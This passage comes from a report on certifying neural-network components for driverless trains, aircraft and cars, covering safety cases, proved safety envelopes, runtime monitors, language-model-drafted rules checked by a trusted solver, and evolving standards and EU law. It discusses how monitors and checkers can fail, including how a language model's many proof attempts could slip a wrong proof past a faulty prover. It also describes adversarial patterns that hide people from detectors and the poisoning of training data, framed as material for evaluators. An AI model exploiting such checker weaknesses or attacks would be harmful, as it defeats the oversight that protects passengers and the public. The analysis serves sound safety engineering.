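The hours also count only for the network the operator used and the operating domain in which it ran. One traffic-sign network in the 2026 competition was right for 96.5 per cent of German signs, 88.2 per cent of Belgian signs and 81.5 per cent of Chinese signs, although the test included only types of sign that also exist in Germany. Its error rate was thus more than three times as high for Belgian signs as for German ones, and more than five times as high for Chinese signs. A railway that extends its service from day to night faces the same problem. If a tenth of the running takes place at night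 and the failure rate during those hours is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the overall rate is at least 10⁻⁸ per hour, however good the daytime record is. The operator would also need a separate argument for reusing any of the old hours after retraining the network or replacing the camera.

### A safety case in place of the missing specification

No single kind of evidence is sufficient here, so engineers try to combine several. Tambon and colleagues, who reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020, found that researchers mostly studied robustness, uncertainty, explanation and verification separately. A safety case has to connect them. The best-known guide to writing one for a learned component is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues published at the University of York in 2021. It has six stages, which for the train would look roughly like this:

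1. The team sets out what the network does in the train and which hazards it can contribute to.
2. It turns the requirement to stop in time into requirements for the network, such as detection at 210 metres and the permitted error rates, and argues that these are sufficient.
3. It writes requirements for the data and justifies any gaps, for instance in the number of wheelchair users.
4. It trains the network and records why it chose this design.
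5. It tests the network on data kept apart from training, and adds proofs where these are possible.
6. It installs the network in the train, checks that the assumptions hold there and plans how to monitor them.

At each stage the team writes part of an argument and attaches the evidence. This argument takes the place of the refinement proofs in B. The team argues that its images are a fair sample of the set *P*, which it never defines, and that the network performs well enough on them. Borg and colleagues showed in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) that this is feasible by publishing a complete safety case of this kind for a system that brakes for pedestrians. They tested the system in a simulator and added a component that rejects images unlike the training data.

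The weakest part of such an argument is usually the claim that the sample represents real situations, since nobody knows their full distribution. AMLAS requires the team to state and defend its choice of data, so an assessor can see the assumptions behind the claim, but those assumptions may still be false.

Some critics object to safety cases in general. Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports them. She would rather they look for ways it could be dangerous. A common example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, although the Nimrod safety case had been finished the year before. Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009)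 that a careful safety case would have been the best chance to find the faults. The people who produced the actual one had assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

Defenders of safety cases can reply that this was a bad one and that a sceptical assessor would have rejected it. That is probably true, but it means the outcome depends on the quality of the assessor, who also needs some standard for rejecting an argument. Tambon and colleagues describe an American proposal to replace detailed rules for aircraft software with three broad properties: the developers have specified the right behaviour, the software has that behaviour, and anything extra it does is harmless. They note that the proposal is hard to enforce without a clear list of criteria, and that few seem to have adopted it. AMLAS gives much more guidance, but it also leaves the team to propose how many images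 are enough and which error rate is acceptable.

Line 14 also needed people to judge its requirements, assumptions and tests, but an assessor could check the central claim about the software by rerunning the proof. The corresponding claim for a learned detector depends on judgment, and the best check on that judgment is operating experience. For a target of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour, a large fleet can provide enough experience within months, provided that a missed person does no harm during the trial, for instance because a driver is still watching. For SIL 4, it would take decades at best, and the train would have to run relying on the argument long before anyone could test it.

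## Enclosing an AI component in proved software

Even a fleet of 1,000 trains would have to run for decades to confirm that its learned detector met SIL 4. Engineers can avoid having to claim SIL 4 for the network if they prove the software around it instead of the network, so that the network's mistakes cannot cause an accident. Line 14 opened with a similar arrangement, in which proved software could apply the emergency brake whatever the ordinary driving software did.

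### What a safety envelope needs

The proved layer is called a safety envelope. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the general pattern, known as Simplex. A learned controller normally runs the system, and a monitor checks whether it would break a safety condition. If it would, a simpler, verified controller takes over. The simpler controller does not have to do the same job as the learned one, so on a railway it can be the emergency brake.

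Suppose a neural network decides when a train accelerates and brakes. The train is travelling at 20 metres per second, needs 210 metres to stop and must not pass a point at 1,000 metres. If *p* is its position, the envelope checks in every cycle that

*p* + 210 ≤ 1,000

The network keeps control up to 790 metres, and then the envelope brakes whatever command the network gives. An assessor can judge this software without examining the network, provided that three conditions hold:

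- A simple check can recognise a dangerous output. Here it takes one addition and one comparison.
- A safe fallback exists. The train can stop.
- The check has trustworthy inputs of its own. If the measured position is 20 metres too low, the envelope brakes at 810 metres and the train stops at 1,020.

A network that detects people on the track is much harder to enclose. The train can still stop, but a simple check cannot tell when the network has missed a person, because the check would have to detect the person itself.

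### The shunting yard in the KI-LOK project

KI-LOK, a German research project that ran from 2021 to 2024, tried to build such an envelope for a locomotive in a shunting yard, where trains are taken apart and reassembled. The signalling company Thales Deutschland, now part of Hitachi Rail, supplied the case study. In *Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb*, the University of Düsseldorf's final report on the project, Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) conclude that correct obstacle detection cannot be described mathematically. They therefore modelled only the outer shell of the system, including the decision to brake, and relied on tests for the network.

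Their B model contains the track, points, signals and obstacles, together with the steering system. It represents the network only by its possible reports, which may be right, wrong or missing. The team used the model checker ProB, which searches the states a model can reach, to check that the train never gets into a dangerous situation as long as the network recognises everything correctly. ProB confirmed this for reduced versions of the model, but the full model had too many states to check. Even the conventional part of this system therefore had weaker evidence than the software of line 14.

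The team added a shield, written as part of the B model, that checks the network's reports against a map of the yard's signals. The shield ignores any signal the network reports where the map shows none, and it stops the train if the network reports nothing where the map shows a signal.

The other protection is a conventional image-processing program that checks each detection. This approach, called certified control, comes from Daniel Jackson's group at MIT. With each detection, the network must supply a "certificate" containing the image, the type of sign and a box marking its position. The checker cuts out the box and looks for two shapes of similar size and angle, because the three signs covered all show a pair of semicircles. The angle is 0 degrees for "stop", 45 for "track free" and 90 for a third sign that also permits movement. The prototype tolerates an error of 18 degrees, so a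 stop sign would have to appear tilted by at least 27 degrees to pass as "track free".

In 2025, Roßbach and Leuschel published a larger test of this checker. They pasted 74,935 signs into 45,472 railway pictures, many of them blurred or darkened to provoke mistakes, and tried three sizes of network.

| Network size (parameters) | Wrong detections without checker | Wrong detections with checker | Correct detections without checker | Correct detections with checker |
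|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million | 17,440 | 1 | 40,563 | 32,902 |
| 11.2 million | 3,044 | 1 | 49,052 | 39,843 |
| 25.9 million | 10,135 | 0 | 41,598 | 37,793 |

The checker removed almost every wrong detection but also rejected thousands of correct ones. Assuming the smallest network reported each sign at most once, the share of signs with a correct report fell from 54 per cent before checking to 44 per cent after it. Roßbach and Leuschel give a smaller drop, from 71 to 66 per cent. Their figures can be derived from the counts only by leaving out every sign that the network misread or the checker rejected, but a train would have no valid reading of those signs, just as it would have none of the signs the network missed.

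Nobody has proved the checker correct so far, and it relies on a standard image-processing library that nobody has verified. It also uses the same picture as the network, so if the camera froze on an image of a "track free" sign, both programs would keep accepting it. Leuschel and colleagues see little prospect of extending the checker to other signs and objects.

### Five hundred simulated runs

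In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues connected the network and the checker to the B model. At each step, the simulator picked a picture from real videos of the yard to match the train's position and the state of the signals. The network analysed the picture, and the B model updated the steering system. The simulator then either moved the train or, a quarter of the time, changed something in the yard, such as a signal. A run ended when a dangerous situation arose or the train could go no further.

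The team ran 500 simulations for each combination of protections. In one variant, the checker did not check reports of stop signals, so that it could not wrongly reject them. The distances are in the model's own units.

| Shield | Checker | Safe runs | Distance travelled | False detections | Correct detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100% | 6.4 | 500 | none |
| No | Except for stop signals | 100% | 6.1 | 500 | none |
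| No | Yes | 63.2% | 221.2 | 0 | 2,335 |
| Yes | No | 82.8% | 247.8 | 20,611 | 9,155 |
| Yes | Except for stop signals | 80.4% | 247.0 | 20,993 | 8,929 |
| Yes | Yes | 63.0% | 216.8 | 0 | 2,094 |

The perfect score without any protection is worthless because the network kept reporting nonexistent stop signals. The train halted almost at once in every run and never came near a real signal. Both protections filtered out these false signals and let the train move, which made dangerous behaviour possible.

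With the shield alone, 86 of the 500 runs ended in a dangerous situation. Adding the checker raised the number to 185. This surprised the researchers, who found the reason in the recorded runs.

When the checker rejects a detection, the steering system receives no report. This is harmless when the train first approaches a signal, because the shield stops the train if it has no reading. But suppose the network correctly reports "track free" and the checker accepts it, so the shield lets the train continue. If the signal then changes to stop and the checker rejects the network's correct report of the change, the shield does not intervene, because it already has a reading for that signal. The train runs past the stop signal. Gruteser and colleagues also found that the checker had particular trouble confirming genuine stop signals.

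The variant that exempted stop signals supports this explanation, because it had only 98 dangerous runs. That is slightly more than the 86 without a checker, but the difference could easily be chance. The checker therefore brought no measurable benefit once the shield was in place. It had little opportunity to help, since most of the network's errors seem to have been phantom stop signals, which the shield already ignored.

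The percentages are little guide to how safe a well-made system could be, because the Düsseldorf team did not try to train a very good network. They wanted one that would make mistakes for their methods to find. A rejection is safe only if the system responds to it safely, and this is the result that should carry over to other systems. Rejecting "track free" makes the train more cautious, but rejecting "stop" may leave an old permission in force.

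### When the network misses something

The checker cannot help when the network overlooks a signal or a person. The shield deals with some missed signals because the map shows where to expect them, but Gruteser and colleagues conclude that knowing the signals' positions is not enough and that they need a better shield against missed detections.

One remedy would be to let each permission expire. Suppose the camera takes ten pictures a second and the train brakes unless at least one of the last ten has produced an accepted "track free". A missed stop signal would then do little harm, because the permission would expire within a second. A locomotive moving at 25 km/h would travel about 7 metres in that time, plus its braking distance. If each picture had a 44 per cent chance of an accepted reading, independently of the others, all ten would fail about 0.3 per cent of the time. But consecutive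 pictures of a dirty or badly lit sign tend to fail together, so unnecessary stops would probably be more frequent.

This remedy works only because a signal is always there, showing one of two indications. People are not usually on the track, and no map shows where they will appear. If the network detects nobody, the shield has no basis for treating that result as an error.

*Redundancy* is another possible answer. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) proposes several detection channels for driverless freight trains and calculates the hazard rate assuming that the channels fail independently. If two independent channels each miss one person in 1,000, both miss only one person in a million. But if all the misses happen in fog, which is present during 1 per cent of encounters, each channel misses one person in ten in fog. Even if their errors are otherwise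 unrelated, both then miss one person in 100 in fog and one in 10,000 overall, a hundred times as many as if the channels were independent. An assessor would therefore want evidence that the channels do not share such weaknesses, for instance because one uses radar and the other a camera.

### Asking for evidence that the track is free

Engineers can also change what the network has to detect. *New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) presents a design for the International Union of Railways in which the network detects a free track instead of obstacles. A missed detection is then safe, because the train gets no permission to move.

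The network marks the path of the rails in the picture from one camera. A safety controller then looks for rails along those lines in the picture from a second camera. It checks that they are parallel and 1,435 millimetres apart, and that the curves and slopes are possible on a railway. If so, it calculates how far the free track extends; otherwise it reports a distance of zero. Henon considers the method best suited to problems like this one, where a solution is difficult to find but fairly simple to check.

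The safety argument does not depend on the network. The developers trained the network on 650 pictures from a train simulation game, and it reached about 90 per cent accuracy, which is far too low for a safety function. CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* explains that the company carried out the study. Lecomte (2025), in *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs*, reports that CLEARSY has developed the controller in B for a safety-grade computer. This is still a proof of concept, and Lecomte does not address full certification.

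The central property is that the reported distance must always be shorter than the actual free distance. Proof can show that the code implements the geometry correctly, but it cannot establish the physical assumption that only a free track can look like two parallel lines the right distance apart.

That assumption seems doubtful. Suppose the track is straight, the camera is above its centre line, and a person half a metre wide is standing midway between the rails 100 metres ahead. The person's shoulders are 25 centimetres from the centre line and each rail is about 72 centimetres from it, so a line of sight past the shoulder reaches the rail only at 100 × 72/25 = 288 metres, and both rails are in full view up to that distance. A controller that examined only the rails could report 288 metres of free track despite the person at 100 metres, and a train that needs 210 metres to stop would hit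 them.

The controller could also examine the strip between the rails, but it would have to distinguish a person from a shadow, a puddle or a patch of dark ballast. Henon notes that a real system would combine several types of sensor. A laser scanner could measure whether something rises above the track without recognising what it is. This would again give the controller a simple check, though it might stop the train for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

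### Monitors for a taxiing aircraft

Aviation has an extra difficulty because its software standard, DO-178C, calls for confidence that a program contains no unintended functions. Engineers normally trace the code back to requirements, but they cannot do this with a network's weights. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) argues for monitors that stop any unexpected behavior in the network from affecting safety.

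Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace tried this on an aircraft taxiing along a runway. A network estimated the aircraft's distance from the centre line using camera images, and the steering relied on this estimate. Three conventional monitors calculated the same distance from satellite navigation, the painted line and inertial sensors, respectively. The system used the monitor with the highest confidence, and commanded the aircraft to continue, slow down or halt. The team generated the software for these decisions from formal specifications, with a proof that it was correct.

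One monitor uses an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration, so a constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes a position error of 4.5 metres after 30 seconds. The system therefore uses this monitor only when the other two are unavailable, starting from their last good estimate. Slowing down first gives the network and the monitors time to recover and avoids some unnecessary stops on a runway, where other aircraft may need to land.

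To test the monitors, the team deliberately trained the network on inadequate data. One version was trained only on morning images and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. The website of the Assured Autonomy research programme reports that the monitors were also effective against a simulated defect on Boeing's test platform. Cofer gives no number of runs or rate of missed interventions, so the demonstration shows that the mechanism can work but not how reliable it is.

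Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors that are easier to verify than the network. They could here, because other instruments can measure the distance to a centre line. But if satellite navigation is good enough to check the network, it might be good enough to steer the aircraft without the network. The network is useful only if it does better than the monitors in normal operation. A monitor with an error of three metres, for example, could keep an aircraft on a wide runway but would be a poor guide to the centre line.

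An aircraft in flight cannot halt, so its fallback has to be another manoeuvre or another pilot. Cofer (2023) describes a formal analysis that found a case where a Boeing collision-avoidance network did not turn the aircraft away from an oncoming intruder. A fallback for this network would need its own way of avoiding the collision, and engineers would have to prove that it took over early enough. When the US Air Force let AI fly its X-62A test aircraft, the fallback was safety pilots on board, who could disengage the AI but never had to, according to Edwards Air Force Base.

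Shields have done better in simulated motorway driving, where Leuschel and colleagues found that they greatly reduced the number of dangerous situations. This is presumably because the software received the positions of other cars as numbers rather than having to find them in pictures. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) prove for a similar case that an abstract car controller never causes a collision, however long it drives, and use this result to examine neural controllers. The guarantee applies to an actual car only if its brakes and surroundings behave as the model assumes.

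### Letting AI write what a trusted tool can check

Engineers can also use AI before the product enters service. A language model might write a program, a proof or a rule for checking data, which a smaller trusted program then checks and either accepts or rejects. If Atelier B accepts each step of a proof, it doesn't matter who or what suggested the steps. CLEARSY has begun to explore using AI to suggest the proof steps that engineers on Météor had to work out themselves.

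*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) describes a CLEARSY project that uses Anthropic's model Claude to write rules for railway data. ETCS is the European train control system for main lines, and its computers depend on large amounts of data about the track. In 2019, a French high-speed train under ETCS control crossed a set of points at 165 km/h where the limit was 100 km/h. The accident investigators recommended that assessors of ETCS data validation use tools for verification, testing and formal proof.

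Claude reads the project's database and drafts rules in the mathematical language of B. A solver applies the rules to the data, and an engineer reviews every draft. The team extracted 147 rules from the ETCS specifications. The solver can check 43 of them using only a description of the track. Claude has drafted 22 of these so far, along with 60 rules based on engineering practice.

One rule requires balises, the transponders that send data to passing trains, to be at least five metres apart within a group. Checking this rule on a demonstration database took about seven seconds. The team also ran 42 rules on data containing deliberate errors. Seven rules reported violations, all of which matched planted errors, 28 reported none, and seven did not apply to any of the data. This is encouraging, but the test showed only that the seven rules that reported violations can catch an error, because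 a rule that accepted everything would also have reported no violations.

In Lecomte and Germain's main example of a successful rejection, the simulator rejected a scenario that Claude had written with correct syntax but without two required checksums. It would have rejected a safe layout for the same reason. The mistakes in Claude's rules are more informative. Some distance rules were too broad, and some confused a position on one piece of track with a position on the whole line. Either the tools or the reviewers caught these mistakes. CLEARSY has not yet published how many drafts the reviewers accepted, corrected or rejected.

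### Certifying the product instead of the AI

If engineers accept a program because of its proof, an assessor does not need to know how the language model that wrote the program was trained. The finished program is a fixed text, so replacing the model with a newer one does not change it. By contrast, a neural network inside a safety envelope still runs on the train, and its errors may cause unnecessary stops or lead to situations the envelope does not cover.

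A weaker language model should mainly create more work. Lecomte and Germain expect to need one for real customer data, which they cannot send to an outside company's model. The weaker model would produce more bad drafts, and they do not yet know how much extra time reviewers would need. They argue that this is acceptable because the solver rejects any draft that breaks its rules, whichever model wrote it.

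When Vibecheck, the AI-written tool for verifying neural networks, reports a counterexample, anyone can check it by running the network on that input and seeing whether the rule fails. A report that no counterexample exists is much harder to check unless it comes with a proof.

The checker has to withstand many more attempts than before. Suppose a fault in a prover lets through one wrong proof in 10,000. An engineer who tries ten wrong proofs has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting one accepted. A language model that tries 5,000 has a chance of about 39 per cent, even without any intent to deceive. A false rule added to the prover, or a contradiction in the model's assumptions, would be worse, because every later attempt could use it. Validating added proof rules, which took so much care on line 14, would therefore matter even more.

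No checker can reject a program for meeting the wrong specification. Suppose the requirement is that the doors stay closed while a train is moving, and the specification says

measured_speed > 0 ⇒ doors_closed = TRUE

If the speed sensor reads zero below 3 km/h, a program can open the doors of a train rolling at 2 km/h and still satisfy the specification. The proof would succeed whether a person or an AI had written the program. An experienced programmer or a language model might catch the problem while writing the code, but a model that had also drafted the specification could easily repeat the same mistake.

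The balise rule shows how small such an error can be. The solver stores distances in hundredths of a metre, so five metres becomes 500. A rule with 5 instead of 500 is still valid B, but it accepts balises five centimetres apart. Some of the project's early distance rules contained unscaled values, which the team found and corrected. A test with two balises three metres apart would expose the mistake, but someone has to think of that test and know that the correct result is "violation". Lecomte and Germain accept that a wrong rule lets errors through, and they leave the review of rules to people. Since Claude can draft rules much faster than engineers can compare them with the ETCS specifications, that review is likely to limit how fast the work goes.

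## Certification rules being written for AI components

If a supplier applied in December 2026 for a certificate for a camera and neural network that detect people on the track, a Common Criteria laboratory could examine how well the product resists attack, and the French testing institute LNE could audit how the company develops its AI. Neither would confirm that the network detects people reliably enough for a driverless train. Railways have no standard procedure for checking this, and the rules in preparation would not create one soon.

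### Adapting the Common Criteria

In February 2026, ISO/IEC began a project to make the Common Criteria usable for AI. The planned document, ISO/IEC 26160, would leave the existing requirements in place. According to ISO/IEC, it will explain how the relevant assurance requirements apply to AI and give evaluators corresponding notes for individual tasks. The drafters are also considering a new class of security functions for AI. A working group has prepared a draft, but laboratories cannot yet issue results against it.

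Evaluators need such notes because they learn little about a neural network from some of their usual tasks. From EAL4 upwards, for example, they read source code, but a network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights. A note could direct them to examine the training data and the training program as well.

The boundary of the evaluation is a more basic problem. The Common Criteria assume that the customer installs the IT product on its own premises. *WG3 Liaison Statement to CCUF Nurnberg March 2026* (2026), from ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3, the working group in charge of the standard, lists AI among the technologies that may not fit this assumption. The group is studying whether to redefine the object of an evaluation, and in March it extended the study by six months.

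The same group is working on ISO/IEC 25959, a table for rating attacks on image recognition that could be used for face recognition, video surveillance and autonomous driving. *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology* (2026), a talk summary for the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome, explains that eight editors from China, Korea, Japan and the United States are developing realistic attack scenarios for the table. They may later test the ratings on a model product.

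The general scale in the evaluators' manual, ISO/IEC 18045, shows why AI needs a table of its own. Evaluators give each obstacle a number of points and add them up. Suppose an attacker designs a printed pattern that hides its wearer from the network:

| Obstacle | The designer of the pattern | Someone who downloads it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to two weeks: 2 | Up to a day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | None: 0 |
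| Knowledge of the product | Restricted documents: 3 | Public information: 0 |
| Access | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 12 | 1 |

With a total of 12, the network could pass at AVA_VAN grade 2 but not at grade 3, which requires at least 14. Once the pattern is on the internet, the total falls to 1 and the network fails at every grade. Smart cards are less exposed to this, because someone copying a published attack usually still needs the victim's card and laboratory equipment.

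### A protection profile and a French proposal

The programme for the 2026 ICCC, held in Rome from 28 September to 1 October, had sessions on AI on several days. In one of them, Ilyes Azouani of the French laboratory CLR Labs was to present a protection profile for machine-learning systems of any kind. Its modules let a developer add requirements to suit the product. According to ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026), most current work evaluates the security of an AI model by attacking the model itself. CLR Labs instead uses ordinary penetration testing, aimed at the assets specific to AI systems.

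For the train, evaluators could try to replace the file that contains the network's weights. Laboratories already know how to do that, and an attacker who succeeded could blind the train completely. But someone could also fool the network through the camera, without touching the computer, by wearing a misleading pattern beside the track. Evaluators who concentrate on breaking into the system may give too little attention to such attacks.

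The French agency ANSSI and the country's licensed laboratories have been working on a broader method since 2025. ICCC's *French Proposal for Evaluating Products Integrating AI* (2026) describes a generic approach that extends the Common Criteria and prescribes no particular use or assurance level. ANSSI was to present it with the Serma group, whose laboratory examined Gemalto's Java Card. ANSSI now wants other countries to approve it. Without their agreement, companies could face a different AI evaluation in each country.

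A developer can apply for an ordinary certificate without waiting for any of these documents. The developer then chooses the claims and the boundary, as Thales did for its interpreter, and can leave the AI outside that boundary. In March 2025, the Swedish company Clavister announced an EAL4+ certificate for its "AI-powered" firewall software. Three months later, Clavister (2025) clarified that the AI functions were not part of the security target, so the certificate, though genuine, gave customers no assurance about them.

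### Attacks and ordinary mistakes

Even if the evaluation included the AI component, a security certificate would cover its resistance to attack but not its correct behaviour. ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle* defines the security of an AI system as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability against an attacker, whereas wrong answers and poor performance are matters of safety.

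A security evaluation should uncover weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, such as a pattern that makes a train's neural network overlook the person wearing it. If the network overlooks someone in a dark coat at dusk, the train hits that person too, but this weakness is outside the evaluation's scope, however common dark coats are. This narrow scope is also why the evaluation doesn't need a complete specification.

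ANSSI makes an exception for mistakes that help an attacker. For instance, an AI system that turns everyday language into firewall rules might write a rule that lets in too much traffic, which an intruder could exploit without having caused the mistake. Similarly, a programming assistant might produce vulnerable code. Evaluators of such products would have to look at some ordinary mistakes too.

### Rail, aviation and road vehicles

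ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a 2024 report on AI in safety-related systems. In discussing it, Lefebvre Renard and colleagues note that engineers cannot simply apply their usual measures of thorough testing to AI. One such measure is code coverage, the share of a program's instructions that the tests have run. A typical neural network runs the same instructions for every image, so a single picture of an empty track can give complete coverage without testing whether the network detects a person. TR 5469 recommends monitoring the AI during operation and building safeguards around it. ISO and IEC are preparing a more detailed document, TS 22440.

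| Sector | What takes the place of the specification | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | Nothing yet for safety functions | An independent assessor, before the authority decides |
| Aviation | An operating domain, data requirements and performance targets | The aviation authority |
| Road | Safety requirements for the AI, data requirements and a safety case | The manufacturer's assessor and, for the vehicle, the approval authority |

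The current standard for railway software is EN 50716, published as *Railway Applications* (2023) by CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards. Its table of techniques for software architecture lists AI and machine learning as item 13. CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023/prA1:2026* (2026) explains that the table neither recommends AI nor advises against it for software below SIL 1. The older EN 50128 rated AI "not recommended" from SIL 1 upwards. Under these standards, a supplier can still use a technique with that rating, but has to justify it and convince the assessor.

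A draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), adds guidance on AI but no new technical requirements. The committee collected comments until 26 June 2026, and CENELEC plans to publish the amendment in April 2027. The amendment is intended to point out the potential of AI outside safety-critical functions and to clarify that the table of techniques does not strictly apply to support tools. This would help a company that uses a language model to suggest proof steps or draft data rules, but the supplier of an AI-based obstacle detector would still have no agreed way to reach even SIL 1.

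The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, published guidance in March 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works with them as a team. The guidance does not cover systems that act without human supervision. Its central idea is "learning assurance", which requires developers to justify their choice of data, document the training and show that the network performs about as well on new data as it did in development. This replaces tracing the network's weights back to requirements. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI.

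Aircraft makers and authorities have been writing a matching standard, ED-324/ARP6983, through the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE. It was still a draft at the end of 2025. It covers networks that are trained in advance and frozen before use, which avoids the problem of software that changes between flights. It most closely resembles the line 14 process in making developers write down requirements at each stage and show how the next stage meets them, but the final link rests on test data instead of proof.

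**Road vehicles.** ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi, writing for the test-equipment company Horiba, describe it as the car industry's answer to the safety problems of AI. A PAS is a provisional document that ISO can publish before it has enough agreement for a full standard. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the manufacturer derives safety requirements for the AI from those for the vehicle, sets requirements for the data, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. A manufacturer that follows the document still needs a vehicle authority's approval to sell a car, and the UN and EU rules for that approval do not require ISO/PAS 8800.

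### AI components that already have approval

Railways still keep AI out of safety functions, but cars already rely on it. In December 2021, Germany's vehicle authority approved Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that can drive in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h while the driver does something else. The system partly depends on learned image recognition. After tests and a review of the safety concept, the authority approved the complete system under a UN regulation, without giving the neural network its own safety integrity level (SIL). Drive Pilot is often called a "level 3" system, a term that describes how the car and the driver share the driving and is unrelated to SIL 3.

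In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the sale of IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina and decides without a doctor whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist. In a trial with 900 patients, it recognised 87.4 per cent of those with the disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 89.5 per cent of those without it. That miss rate is tolerable in screening because the disease usually develops slowly and patients with a negative result come back a year later, whereas a train that fails to detect a person on the track cannot correct the error later.

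Neither approval required a complete specification of the images. The authorities could accept statistical evidence because a trial could demonstrate the required performance, or because they judged the whole vehicle rather than the network alone. The approvals support the idea that AI can pass an outside assessment, but they are not a precedent for SIL 4.

### When the EU AI Act requires an outside assessor

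The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to AI in many industries and sets its main requirements for "high-risk" systems. Their providers, meaning the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, arrange human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Before selling a system, the provider must show that the system complies. For some types of system, an outside assessor, which the Act calls a notified body, has to check this.

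The EU postponed these obligations through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The technical standards and many national authorities were not ready. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the new dates and the reasons for the changes.

| AI system | Who assesses it | Obligations apply from |
|---|---|---|
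| Biometric system, such as face recognition | The provider, if it fully applies the official standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as choosing job applicants or controlling the electricity supply | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety component of a product such as a lift or medical device | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |
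| Safety component of a car, aircraft or main-line train | The sector's usual assessors and authorities | When sector rules adopt the requirements |

The official standards in the first row are called "harmonised standards". If a provider follows one that the EU has cited in its Official Journal, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. Some product laws also let manufacturers that follow harmonised standards assess their own products. The Omnibus confirms that they keep this option when the product contains a high-risk AI component. A system can therefore be classed as high-risk without an independent assessor having examined it.

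The provider also has some influence over whether its system counts as high-risk. A product component counts only if it has a safety function, which depends on the purpose the provider gives it. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or automation does not qualify. If a network controls a machine and proved software around it prevents accidents, the provider could argue that only the proved software has a safety function. That may be right if the proved software covers every danger. Otherwise, the network can still cause an accident, and the authorities would have to question the stated purpose.

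A company that has sold one unit of a system before the deadline can also keep selling that type without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to leave old designs unchanged, much as a Common Criteria certificate can discourage a customer from installing a patch.

There may also be too few assessors. Under certain conditions, notified bodies that already examine products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the obligations for those products begin. Bodies that want to continue must obtain a new designation under the Act before the period ends.

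### The law that applies to a métro

Most of the Act does not apply directly to AI in trains. Articles 102 to 109 instead require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account in the rules for each transport sector, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. For rail, the relevant law is Directive (EU) 2016/797, which the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists among the amended laws. The Omnibus has also moved machinery into this group of sectors, with a deadline of 2 August 2028 for matching requirements.

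Directive 2016/797 covers main-line railways and expressly excludes métros. The AI Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components for road traffic and for the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water, but not for rail. A neural network that detected people on the track of line 14 would therefore apparently not be subject to the Act's high-risk obligations. A system that identified passengers on the platform by their faces would be subject to them, if the law allowed its use at all.

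French law would still require an assessment of the track detector by an approved independent body, and the prefect's permission. This requires more independence than much of the Act, which often lets the provider assess its own system. But French métro law contains no method that the independent body or the prefect's advisers could use to judge a neural network, and EN 50716 offers them little help.

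The detector may also have to meet security rules under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products in general and has no exception for railways. Most of the act's obligations begin in December 2027. A supplier selling the camera and its software to RATP would probably have to meet them, regardless of how the AI Act applies to métros.

### Using a security certificate under the AI Act

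Under Article 42 of the AI Act, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's cybersecurity requirements if it has a certificate from an EU cybersecurity scheme. The presumption applies only if the EU has published a reference to the scheme in its Official Journal, and only as far as the certificate covers the requirements. The EUCC, the EU's version of the Common Criteria scheme, is the obvious candidate. A certificate like Clavister's would not create this presumption for the AI functions, because the evaluation excluded them.

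A provider can also rely on the Cyber Resilience Act. If a high-risk system meets that law's essential requirements and the manufacturer's declaration covers the relevant points, it counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. Both routes apply only to cybersecurity, so the provider still has to show that the system is accurate and robust, even though Article 15 of the AI Act contains all three requirements.

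A European draft standard, prEN 18282, is meant to spell out the cybersecurity part. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) deals with five kinds of problem:

- An attacker alters the training data.
- An attacker tampers with a ready-made component that the developer uses in training.
- Someone designs an input to make the model give a wrong answer.
- An attacker extracts confidential information.
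- The model has a flaw that an attacker can exploit.

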